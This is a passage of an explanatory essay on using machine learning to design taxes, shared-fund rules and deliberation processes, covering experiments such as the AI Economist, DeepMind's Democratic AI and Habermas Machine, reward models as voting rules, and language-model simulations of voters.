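People could easily read the schedule, which is only seven numbers, but they couldn't find out why the numbers are what they are. Zheng and colleagues write that the simulated economies are too complex for anyone to give an intuitive explanation of the taxes. A voter who asks why $50,000 has a higher rate than $300,000 could be told only that the schedule scored well.

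### The test with people

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned tax on paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. It scored higher than Saez's formula on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes, but it was only about as good at balancing equality and productivity, which the planner had been trained to do. Its 16 percent lead on that balance in simulation disappeared with real people. That fits the Democratic AI experiments, where a system trained on perfectly rational players did poorly with human ones. Tacchetti and colleagues call the human results "somewhat equivocal", and the 2022 article leaves them out.

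As Zhang and colleagues point out, the planner's goal was fixed and not subject to a vote, and the participants may not have shared it. Fixing the goal is a reasonable way to test a training method, and Zheng and colleagues say plainly that their taxes aren't ready for the real world. But it means nobody knows whether the public would object to the goal, to the rates, or to neither. Tacchetti and colleagues' remark about politics is a sensible guess.

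### Managing a common pool

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), some of the DeepMind researchers who had earlier trained a system to win votes instead trained one to maximise the total money players took home. Koster and colleagues present this as an advance on maximising votes because it aims at the group's actual long-term welfare.

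Four players depend on a pool that starts with 200 flowers and can never hold more. In each round, a "manager" offers flowers to the players, who decide how many to keep as coins and how many to return. The returned flowers grow by 40 percent. If the manager offers all 200 and the players return 143, the pool is full again and they can keep the other 57 every round, for a total of nearly 2,300 over 40 rounds. If they keep half of every offer instead, the pool shrinks by 30 percent a round and they get a total of about 333. But each player earns more in the short run by keeping more while the others refill the pool.

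As in the earlier experiments, the researchers trained the manager on simulated players that imitated real ones. They then compared it with three simple rules, with 40 groups of real players for each:

| Rule | Games in which somebody was still playing after 40 rounds | Games in which all four were | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offers | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Offers in proportion to what each player last returned | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
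| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Learned rule | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Under equal offers, players returned too little and the pool usually ran out, so the low Gini coefficient mostly means that nobody earned much. Proportional offers kept the pool from running out by excluding players. A player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round and so had nothing to return from then on, which often left a single player with the whole pool.

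Proportional offers were the best of the simple rules, but the learned rule produced about 150 percent more money, with much less inequality. It stopped making offers to players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made a generous offer to draw them back. It shared more equally when the pool was full. All this came from maximising the total, without any reward for equality.

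This is a good result for a welfare sum, and it shows that a crude objective can sometimes produce a fairly decent rule. The learned rule has a smaller advantage in keeping everybody in the game. All four players lasted to the end in about 14 of the 40 games under the learned rule and in 12 under the half-and-half rule.

### The same idea in one line

Koster and colleagues then tried to write down what the manager had learned. Their simple rule mixes equal and proportional offers. The weight on equal offers is (pool/200)^22, where "pool" is the number of flowers left, and proportional offers get the remaining weight. The high power means that the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

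| Flowers in the pool | Weight on equal offers | Offer to a player who returned nothing last round |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players can return only whole coins, so an offer of 0.07 excludes a player from the game. Once the others have refilled the pool, the excluded player gets a real offer and can start again. Koster and colleagues found that letting players back in earlier didn't work because their offers were too small for them to take part properly.

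Real players earned about as much under the simple rule as under the learned one, and the simple rule shared the money more equally. The researchers then trained a new manager on simulated players who had learned from many more human games, and tested it and the simple rule with 80 groups each. Groups earned more in total under the new manager, but their earnings were again more equal under the simple rule. The difference in equality was much clearer than the difference in totals.

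Players also rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and they were more eager to play under it again. This looks like Goodhart's law, because more training raised the total but produced a rule that players liked less than the simple one, which earned less money.

### Did players really prefer the simple rule?

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because people under the two rules read different explanations before playing. Those under the simple rule read that the manager would give flowers to everyone when there were plenty, and would favour those who had returned the most when there were few. Those under the learned rule read only that the manager aimed to make offers so that "all players make the maximum amount of money possible". Koster and colleagues say they made this message less informative on purpose.

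It is not surprising, then, that players found the simple rule easier to understand. The explanation may also have raised its other ratings, since people are more likely to accept a round without flowers if they know why it happened and how it will end. The message about the learned rule could even have lowered that rule's ratings. It told players that everyone would make as much as possible, but the manager was trained to maximise their combined earnings, not each player's. Someone who read the message and then got nothing for three rounds had some reason to feel misled.

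The players also didn't choose between the rules. According to the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), each player rated only the manager they had played with. They used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with eight statements, including "The manager's policy was fair" and "If I played again I would like to play with this manager again". A higher average rating in one set of groups than in another is useful evidence, but it isn't a majority vote.

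The researchers could separate the two effects by explaining both rules to some groups and neither rule to others. They could have explained the learned rule too, because their article describes its behaviour in a few sentences. Until somebody runs that experiment, nobody can tell from the ratings how much of the simple rule's popularity came from the rule and how much from the explanation.

The explanation can't account for the whole contrast, because the players' earnings were more equal under the simple rule. A rule can also raise total earnings while most players earn less. Suppose one rule leaves four players with 160, 50, 50 and 40 coins, and another leaves them with 80, 70, 65 and 65. The total is 20 coins higher under the first rule, but three of the four players earn more under the second. If something like this happened in the experiment, most players had a good reason to prefer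 the simple rule even if they understood both perfectly.

Another experiment is more favourable to the learned rule. Groups that played three games in a row under the new manager earned more in the third game than in the first, while earnings fell under proportional offers. People may come to like a rule better once they have learned how to do well under it, but this experiment didn't include the simple rule.

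The simple rule's main advantage for oversight may be that members can change it. The researchers chose the power of 22 because it earned the most with simulated players, so the simple rule had the same objective as the learned one. But a cooperative that wanted to let people back in sooner could pick a lower number and see what happened, without retraining a neural network.

### When the developer has something to gain

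Some developers openly choose a selfish objective. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a neural network called RegretNet that designs auctions to maximise the seller's revenue. Buyers know that sellers want money, and they can usually choose not to bid. People can't easily opt out of a tax or a benefits rule, so a developer who wanted to profit from one would have more reason to hide that aim.

Zheng and colleagues warn that somebody could manipulate a future version of their system to increase inequality and then present the outcome as the finding of an AI system. This wouldn't require a suspicious-looking objective. Saez's formula shows how it could work. If an extra coin for the top earners counts for nothing, as in the product of equality and productivity, the best tax rate on them is

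1 / (1 + a × e)

Here *a* describes how quickly incomes thin out at the top, and *e* how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. If *e* is 1, a 1 percent rise in the share of income that people keep leads them to earn 1 percent more. If *a* is 1.5, the best rate is 73 percent when *e* is 0.25, but 40 percent when *e* is 1. A developer who wanted lower taxes on the rich could therefore get them without changing the objective, by assuming that the earnings of the rich respond strongly to tax.

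Bad faith would be hard to prove, because honest researchers also disagree about *e*. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the best tax rates range from about 20 to 80 percent under different assumptions about it. In the simulated economy, Zheng and colleagues estimated *e* at 0.87 with a standard statistical method, but Saez's formula worked best when they assumed a value of about 3. With *a* at 1.5, those two values give top rates of 43 and 18 percent.

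To detect a developer's interest, outsiders need the simulation as well as the published objective, so that they can change the simulation's assumptions and train the system again. If every doubtful assumption favours the people who paid for the system, that is good evidence of a problem, even if each assumption is defensible on its own. Zheng and colleagues released their simulation and sample training code, and they argue that any real policy should rest on code that people can inspect.

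### Voting on the objective

Researchers were still choosing welfare sums themselves in 2025 and 2026. The system in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (October 2025) maximises a sum of returns even when it designs taxes. This sum stays the same when a coin moves from the poorest person to the richest. The score that Thach, Sha and Chan used for participatory budgeting rules in 2026 also counts fairness, but the researchers chose its weight.

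Zhang and colleagues' proposal would take this choice away from the developer by starting with a vote on the objective. People's goals probably change more slowly than their circumstances, so a system could keep revising a rule to serve the chosen goal without the repeated votes that voting on rules would require. The proposal can also limit how far the rules may change between votes on the objective, which would protect people from sudden changes such as an entirely new tax system.

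The idea is largely untested. Zhang and colleagues built a demonstration in which simulated players pick apples and a planner taxes them, but they report no results from it. The planner's objective is a weighted mix of the total harvest and the worst-off player's harvest. The program assigns each player a random degree of selfishness instead of holding a vote, and uses the average as the weight on the total. With real voters, averaging would encourage exaggeration, because a voter who wanted a weight of 90 percent on the total would have good reason to ask for 100. Taking the median would remove this incentive if preferences are single-peaked, but Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of honest reporting to later research.

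A vote on objectives deals well with a developer who openly chooses a goal that people don't share, but it does much less about the other two problems. If the members vote to maximise "everyone's gains" and the system measures gains in coins, it still ignores effort. The developer also builds the simulation. In Zhang and colleagues' framework, the designer's own preferences can enter the calculation that turns the votes into an objective. They include this partly to cover cases like auctions, where the goal may be revenue, but a cooperative should insist on leaving it out.

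The members also have to understand what they are voting for. Besides the sum of everyone's gains and the gains of the worst-off person, Zhang and colleagues suggest Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's gains together and takes a root. They allow others, so the cooperative could add equality multiplied by productivity. Suppose a system has found four rules for a group of four households. Each formula picks a different one:

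| Formula on the ballot | Coins for each household under the rule it picks |
|---|---|
| Sum | 3, 6, 8, 45 |
| Nash welfare | 6, 9, 10, 25 |
| Equality multiplied by productivity | 7, 10, 12, 12 |
| Worst-off household | 8, 8, 8, 8 |

"Help the worst-off" is an attractive slogan and might well win a vote. Each household would then get 8 coins, although three of the four would be better off with a division of 7, 10, 12 and 12. That division beats each of the others by three votes to one. A majority can therefore choose an objective that produces a rule most would reject. Some households might stand by their choice on principle after seeing the numbers, but others would feel that they had voted for the wording without understanding its effects.

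An obvious improvement is to print the numbers next to the formulas and hold a second vote on the finished rule against the status quo and at least one alternative. Members could then judge the objective by its consequences, which most people find easier than judging a formula. But because nobody has lived under the rules yet, the numbers would be forecasts from the developer's simulated households, and any errors in the simulation would misinform voters.

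## Simulated voters and learned preferences

These forecasts come from simulated households because real ones are expensive. *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) reports that a follow-up to the Democratic AI experiments cost about $40,000 for 1,242 games with real players, or $32 a game. The last stage of training alone took ten million simulated games, which would have cost more than $300 million with real players at the same price.

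### Imitation and its circular problem

Tacchetti and colleagues distinguish two ways to build a simulated voter. One is to work out from people's behaviour what they want, then assume they pursue it sensibly. The other is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce what people did in recorded situations, with no theory of why they did it. Imitation doesn't assume that people are rational, but it is reliable only in situations like the recorded ones.

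Suppose the cooperative of 300 households has ten years of records under equal shares, when most households paid in very little. A model trained on those records has no examples of how these households behave when paying in is worthwhile. It may predict low contributions under every rule, which would leave the system no basis for choosing shares by amount. Records from a period under shares by amount could correct the model, but the cooperative would adopt that rule only if the model had already predicted that it would work well.

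A developer needs a good model of people to find a good rule, but needs people living under that rule to train the model. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a general paradox of the field. In the first Democratic AI experiments, researchers avoided the problem by recording pilot games under a variety of rules, which works if they already have some idea of what a good rule looks like.

### Training the rule and the voters in turns

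HCMD-zero is a method that does without that head start. It goes through the same steps again and again:

1. Start with an untrained network that divides the common fund more or less arbitrarily.
2. Have groups of four people play two games of ten rounds under it, and vote for the game they preferred.
3. Train simulated players on all the games and votes collected so far.
4. Train the network to win the simulated players' votes against copies of itself, then return to step 2 with new people.

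People choose between two games played under the same rule, which still differ by chance because the other players may have been more generous in one of them. The votes therefore contain information about which kinds of game people like, and the system can adjust the rule to make such games more common. The voting model is a weighted sum of the 120 numbers that describe a game, namely what each of four players received, contributed and got back in each of ten rounds. The weights come from the votes, whereas in the earlier experiments the researchers chose the voting formula.

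Balaguer and colleagues stopped after seven rounds and 414 groups, when new versions of the rule no longer gained votes in simulation. They then tested the last version against shares by fraction with new people. It won 54.3 percent of the votes, and at least half at every level of inequality. The result was just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

The rule closely resembles the one from the earlier experiments, which also paid very little to players who contributed little of what they had. In groups where the poorer players received 8 coins, a rich player who contributed nothing while each of the others contributed 2 got about 17 percent of the fund under the fourth version and 6 percent under the seventh. The system learned this rule with a quarter of the data and without any rival rules chosen by the researchers, so those rivals probably didn't cause the cut-off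 in the first project. But the two projects used the same game and a similar type of network, which may explain part of the resemblance.

People also seem to have changed their behaviour as the rule changed. The model of second-round players was 23 percent worse at predicting fourth-round contributions than the fourth-round model, and the third-round model was 14 percent worse. These figures probably exaggerate the shift, because the fourth-round model was a larger network and its training data included the games it was predicting. But accuracy still fell with the age of the model, as one would expect if a model of people goes out of date with each new rule.

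The method's main drawback is that real people have to live under the unfinished rules. That is harmless in a short game for small sums, but no cooperative would let 73 groups of households try out an arbitrary division of their savings. Balaguer and colleagues accept that their method suits only settings where experimenting is safe, and suggest restricting which rules the system may try or starting with a system trained in simulation. The cooperative could also experiment with 1 percent of its return, though people may be less careful when so little is at stake.

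### Tipping points, bluffing and samples

Imitation can also miss sudden changes in a whole group. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people had one. Similarly, many households may be willing to pay in if half of their neighbours do. Records from a year when few paid in would show 300 cautious households, and a model that imitates each household separately would not reveal that a small change could lead nearly all of them to pay in.

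People may also deliberately behave differently if they know their behaviour will train the rule. Suppose the cooperative runs a ten-round trial under shares by amount. A rich household that puts in 10 coins gets 16 back, so by putting in nothing it gives up 6 coins a round, or 60 in all. But its simulated double will then appear likely to quit, and the system may learn to pay rich households more to keep them in. If the final rule pays this household one extra coin a round, it recovers what it lost by bluffing after 60 rounds, which is too long for an experiment but feasible in an institution.

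One household among 300 would barely affect the model, but thirty rich households acting together might change it noticeably. HCMD-zero provides no evidence about this danger, because the people who supplied the training data would not live under the final rule and had nothing to gain by bluffing.

The developer also has to decide whose behaviour to record. Qiu (2024) proves in *Representative Social Choice* that for yes-or-no questions, following the majority of a sample comes close to the best result for the whole population if the sample is random and large enough. To halve the permitted error, a developer needs at least four times as many answers. The number of answers needed also grows with the complexity of the set of possible decisions. A cooperative that can accept or reject each of ten clauses separately needs at least ten times as many answers as one that can only choose between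 two opposite packages, because having more options makes it more likely that one will happen to suit the sample but not the wider population.

The proof does not apply to volunteers. If mostly retired members come to evening meetings, more meetings will give the developer a more precise picture of retired members rather than of the whole membership.

### A learned score is a voting rule

After collecting people's choices, the developer has to combine them. Developers of language models usually train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to give every option a score. The standard version is the Bradley–Terry model. If two options have scores *a* and *b*, the model predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

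1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

When people want different things, an option has no single true quality that they all perceive imperfectly, so training on their comparisons can't simply measure that quality and has to settle the disagreement somehow. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem, which they trace to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues, that if the developer has unlimited comparisons and the model can give each option any score, the learned scores put the options in the order of their Borda scores. An option's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, so the training amounts to the Borda count.

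Suppose three members of the cooperative rank the rules A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of members who prefer each rule to each of the others, and the average of the two shares:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner, but the learned score puts B first. The best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the model predicts 58 percent support for B over A, but 60 percent of the members prefer A. More data wouldn't correct this, since the calculation already assumes a perfect record of everyone's preferences.

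If the developer takes C off the list, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so A is first again. The winner therefore depends on whether the list includes C, an option that nobody ranks first, which violates the last of Arrow's conditions.

B is a defensible choice, since nobody ranks it last, while two of the five members rank A last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over those that divide them, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. A cooperative could reasonably adopt it. But a developer who trains a reward model in the usual way has already adopted the Borda count, perhaps without noticing, and may then tell the members that most of them prefer the highest-scoring rule.

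### Near-copies and majority labels

The Borda count is also sensitive to the near-duplicates that a search tends to produce. Suppose a search adds three near-copies of A to the list, and the members split evenly between any two versions of A:

| Options on the list | Score of A | Score of B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| A, B and C | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |
| A, three near-copies of A, B and C | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |

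No member has changed their mind about A, B or C. The near-copies help A because B is now compared with a version of A more often, and loses each time. Halpern and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, which can express one answer in dozens of ways. A dishonest developer could also easily promote a rule by adding near-copies of it.

A remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang gives an option less weight if the list contains many others close to it, so adding a near-copy hardly changes the scores. But the remedy requires a definition of "close". A measure based on code would treat two rules with almost the same code as near-copies, even though they may treat newcomers very differently.

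Before training, many developers take a majority vote on each pair of options, keep only the winner, and discard the minority's answers as noise. Training on these labels ranks the options by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the five-member example, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first, with or without C. A Condorcet winner always comes first under the Copeland rule, which makes it the better choice for a developer who wants to follow the majority. However, a 3–2 win counts for as much as a 5–0 win, and near-copies of an option can still affect the result when majority preferences form a cycle. A technician could also change the winning rule from B to A while tidying the data, which is uncomfortable.

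Real reward models can do worse than the theorem suggests because they calculate all the scores from shared parameters, so a change that improves one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such a model can rank one option above another even if everyone prefers the second. The proof doesn't show that this is common, but a developer can easily check for it by looking at the pairs on which everyone agrees.

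It also helps to ask each person more than one question. If each person answers only once, an even split between A and B could mean that all the members are nearly indifferent or that they are bitterly divided. Under certain conditions, a second answer from each person is enough to tell which.

### Models that vote for people

A developer with a good model of people's preferences might use it to vote in their place, an idea known as virtual democracy. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, applied it to a self-driving car that can't avoid killing somebody. They learned models of individual preferences from 18.3 million choices between pairs of accidents, made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website (about 14 choices each), and merged these models into one. When the car faces a dilemma, a voting rule applied to the merged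 model picks the outcome.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with two standard kinds of model, all the common voting rules accept the same winner, so nobody has to choose between the rules. In the earlier example with 23 voters, three respectable methods produced three different winners. That conflict disappears here because the merged model gives each option one typical score and treats all remaining disagreement as random variation. If a developer merged the five members above into the scores just calculated, every common voting rule would elect B, so the merging would have decided the result before the vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes a common version that averages everyone's models and follows the average, and cautions that its own results don't show such models to be fit for real use.

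WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues to design an algorithm for matching food donations with recipients, involved the people affected at an earlier stage. Tacchetti and colleagues cite it as an example of an approach in which developers first ask stakeholders which considerations should matter, then combine their preferences with a voting rule such as the Borda count. For the self-driving car, the public had no say in the list of considerations, which included things like the victims' age and sex.

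More recent projects use language models as stand-ins for voters. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested "digital twins" that predict a citizen's choices. The data came from 267 Brazilians who together made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. Gudiño-Rosero trained six models on the choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. All six were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one, even after training on equal numbers of each.

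The twins were most useful when the researchers had asked very few people. The choices of a random 5 percent of the participants, about 13 people, accounted for only 30 percent of the variation in the policies' popularity with the whole group. Adding the twins' predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75 percent. When the initial sample was 25 percent of the participants, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

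### What 85 percent accuracy hides

A model that predicts 85 percent of individual votes correctly could still get the outcome wrong if it replaced a ballot. In the cooperative, it would get 45 of the 300 households wrong. The predicted total would still be exactly right if those errors canceled out, but if they all went in one direction, the model could predict a 120–180 defeat instead of a 165–135 victory.

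Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, looked for errors that don't cancel out by having two language models predict the votes of respondents to a large US election survey, with 5,141 people for the 2020 election and smaller samples for 2012 and 2016. For 2020, both models predicted about 85 percent of individual votes correctly and came within about 3 points of the overall result. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the Democratic share among men 10.6 points too low, and in all three elections it predicted a gap between men and women about three times as wide as the actual gap. Both models put the Democratic share among Native Americans almost 14 points too high, though this figure is imprecise because the group had only 89 people.

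The obvious remedies mostly failed. Asking the model five times did not help, because Claude gave the same answer each time for more than 99 percent of the respondents. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial community raised its error for Native Americans in 2020 from 12 to 26 points. Leaving gender out of the voter's description cut Claude's largest error for men and women by 42 percent, but leaving out race increased the errors for racial groups. Qi and colleagues found no significant loss of individual accuracy in any of these cases, so a developer who checked only individual accuracy would miss how the description affects group errors.

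Other tests show similar weaknesses. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), simulated voters picked the right winner of the 2024 presidential election in eight of nine states. But in California, 98.2 percent of them voted Democratic and none voted Republican, while the real figures were 58.7 and 38.5 percent. On survey data, GPT-4.1 was less accurate than logistic regression, a statistical method that takes little computing power.

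Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, gave language models 24 participatory budgeting problems with about 75 voters each. In one version they removed the votes and left only the voters' age, sex and education. The models sometimes chose better projects without the votes than with them. Damle and Faltings take this as a sign that models can infer what a community wants, but it may equally mean that these models used the votes poorly.

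A personal voting assistant gives advice and leaves the voting to the user, but its advice depends on how it was designed. Many such tools match users' answers to a policy questionnaire with those of candidates or parties. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research that found that seemingly small choices about the questions, or about how to measure similarity, could substantially change the recommendations of one such tool, the Swiss platform Smartvote. Candidates can also exploit such a tool by changing how they report their positions.

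In the AI budget study by Anthis and colleagues, most participants agreed that the agent speaking for them had represented them accurately, but the study did not test this independently. On a ten-point scale, participants rated speaking for themselves 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single AI system 6.1. By that measure, the agents closed about half of the gap between the single system and speaking for oneself, compared with 68 percent on the main satisfaction questionnaire. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and 80 percent were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system.

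### Screening rules or replacing the vote

There is a good case for using simulated voters to screen rules. Members can't vote on every rule that a search turns up, and simulated voters are likely to narrow them down better than a developer's hunch would. Members can also correct one kind of mistake by voting down a rule that the simulation overrated. This happened in the most unequal groups of the Democratic AI experiments, where the learned rule narrowly won the simulated vote and then lost the real one.

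If the simulation underrates a rule that suits households with little schooling, the members can't correct the mistake, because that rule never reaches the ballot. The cooperative could have the developer publish each rule's predicted support by group, and add one randomly chosen discarded rule to every ballot. If the discarded rules regularly did much better than predicted, the members would know not to trust the screening.

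Replacing the vote with a simulation is much harder to justify. The best argument for it is that real votes are unrepresentative too, because many people don't take part. Many of Salahshour and colleagues' players abstained once voting cost them something, whereas a simulation can include every household. It could also make hundreds of small decisions that nobody would turn out to vote on.

But a random sample of real members can do the same job. If the cooperative drew 100 of its 300 households by lot and all of them answered, the result would be within about 8 points of a full vote 19 times out of 20. Nobody can calculate such a margin for a simulated electorate without holding the real vote. Qi and colleagues found errors of more than 10 points in large groups whose total looked accurate.

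Replacing voting with a model would also bring back the circular problem, which HCMD-zero avoided by collecting new votes under each new rule. If a cooperative stopped voting, its model would keep representing the households' preferences as they were when they last answered, and nobody could tell how much those preferences had changed since.

People's preferences might change quickly. Anthis and colleagues asked participants for their preferred budget before and after each process, and the answers changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when people joined the discussion themselves and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. An agent that interviews someone beforehand may therefore defend a budget that the person no longer wants by the end of the discussion.

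## Deliberation: forming preferences before counting them

If discussion changes what people want, a vote held beforehand counts preferences that some voters would have given up. The vote also doesn't record their reasons. If a ballot offers two rules, and some members think the learned rule from the Democratic AI experiments is too harsh on a household that has just paid for a funeral, they can object only by voting for the other rule. In a discussion, the household could explain its situation, someone could suggest a year's grace, and members who had wanted to be strict with free riders might change their minds.

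Aggregation combines the preferences people already have, as voting rules and reward models do. In deliberation, people exchange reasons before a decision and may revise their preferences or think of new options. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) distinguish deliberation from "mere preference aggregation" by its reflection, mutual justification and changes of preference. A group can do both by talking first and voting afterwards.

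Deliberation has improved at least one important mechanism, the US system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe objections that this might be unfair to the elderly and ignore medical urgency. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it.

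The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma behind such delays. Ideally, a democracy would include everybody, count them equally and have them think the matter through, but it can rarely do all three. If each of the cooperative's 300 households spoke for three minutes, the meeting would last 15 hours. A referendum achieves the first two aims. A citizens' assembly, in which a few dozen or a few hundred randomly chosen people discuss an issue, achieves the last two.

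### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tried using language models as a go-between. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named their system the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Groups of about five people spend 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

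1. Each member privately writes a short paragraph of opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible "group statements".
3. A reward model predicts from each member's paragraph how that member would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the group will see.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
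6. The language model redrafts the statement using the critiques, and the predicted and real votes take place again.
7. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. It also prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting the vote.

Control over the result is divided:

| Part of the process | Who or what controls it |
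|---|---|
| The question | The organisers |
| Opinions and critiques | The members |
| The drafts | A language model trained on statements that earlier participants rated highly |
| Which drafts the members see | The reward model's predictions, and a voting rule chosen by the researchers |
| The winner among those drafts | The members |

Members have a real vote, but only on statements that one model has written and another has sifted, and they can't submit their own drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede in their 2026 follow-up that the original system did nothing to ensure varied drafts beyond checking for exact repeats. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the predicted vote, which is the part members can see least of, did most to win people's endorsement. In the follow-up, the researchers also warn that the reward model may misread people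 who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting members see and correct its predictions.

### What changed in the groups

In all, 5,734 British adults took part. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Mediators received some training and a bonus for every winning statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after a correction for those statements being about 20 percent longer. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, though no better at including the minority's. Like the human referees in the investment game, these mediators were beginners, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with professionals.

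The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. Members may have preferred it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another test in which some revised statements ignored the critiques. Members preferred the revisions that used the critiques.

The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, and it rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises it by 40 points, so the average rise amounts to one such move for every five discussions. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's written opinions, but the experiment had no groups whose members talked to each other. Views also converged in rounds where the human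 mediator's statement won, so the procedure may explain more of the change than the AI does.

Minorities kept some influence over the wording. They made up 29 percent of a group on average, and an analysis of the text found that their opinions had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

The most interesting test for majority preference used a representative sample of 200 British residents, who met online for three weekly sessions in 2023 and discussed nine national issues:

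| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and weaker for the rest. Views on Brexit didn't change. On asylum and national pride, a minority became a majority, so the outcome of a vote could have depended on whether people voted before or after three hours of discussion.

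People who dislike the new majority on asylum may suspect that the machine swayed opinion, especially as four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that had seen more statements favouring one side moved further towards that side, and found no reliable link. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate pointed slightly towards a link. The check also measured only which side a statement took, so it could miss influence from the machine's choice of reasons.

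### Is agreement the right goal?

Much of the criticism concerns the system's aim. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions the nature of machine-generated agreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues partly that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system gives humans a secondary role. A *Communications of the ACM* blog post, *Computation and Deliberation*, likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life, whereas the members of these groups never talk to each other.

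People may be franker in private, and Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can record a disagreement instead of hiding it. But the worry about consensus is serious when money is at stake. All 300 households might endorse the statement that a good rule "helps those with less and rewards those who contribute". Shares by fraction, the learned rule and many other rules would fit that statement, so the households would still have to settle which rule to adopt.

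*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system also doesn't tell members anything they don't know. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that equal shares encourage investment, their statement will probably repeat the mistake. Better discussion may not correct it. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups a task in which each person held some of the facts and the group had to pool them to find the best city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator got people to share more, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

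Nobody can easily check whether a statement fairly reflects 1,000 opinions, or whether the model invented some of them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose working in layers. The cooperative could seat its households at 30 virtual tables of ten and produce a statement of common ground at each. It could then combine the tables' statements in three clusters, and combine the three resulting statements into one. Members could inspect every layer. But a view held by three households at every table could drop out at the first layer, even though 90 households hold it in total.

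Members would still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This saves time but loses much of the benefit, because a household that sends a representative doesn't hear what the others say, including about the funeral.

### A list instead of a single statement

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that produces a short list of statements instead of searching for a single one. The statements may contradict each other, but the list is mathematically guaranteed to represent the whole group.

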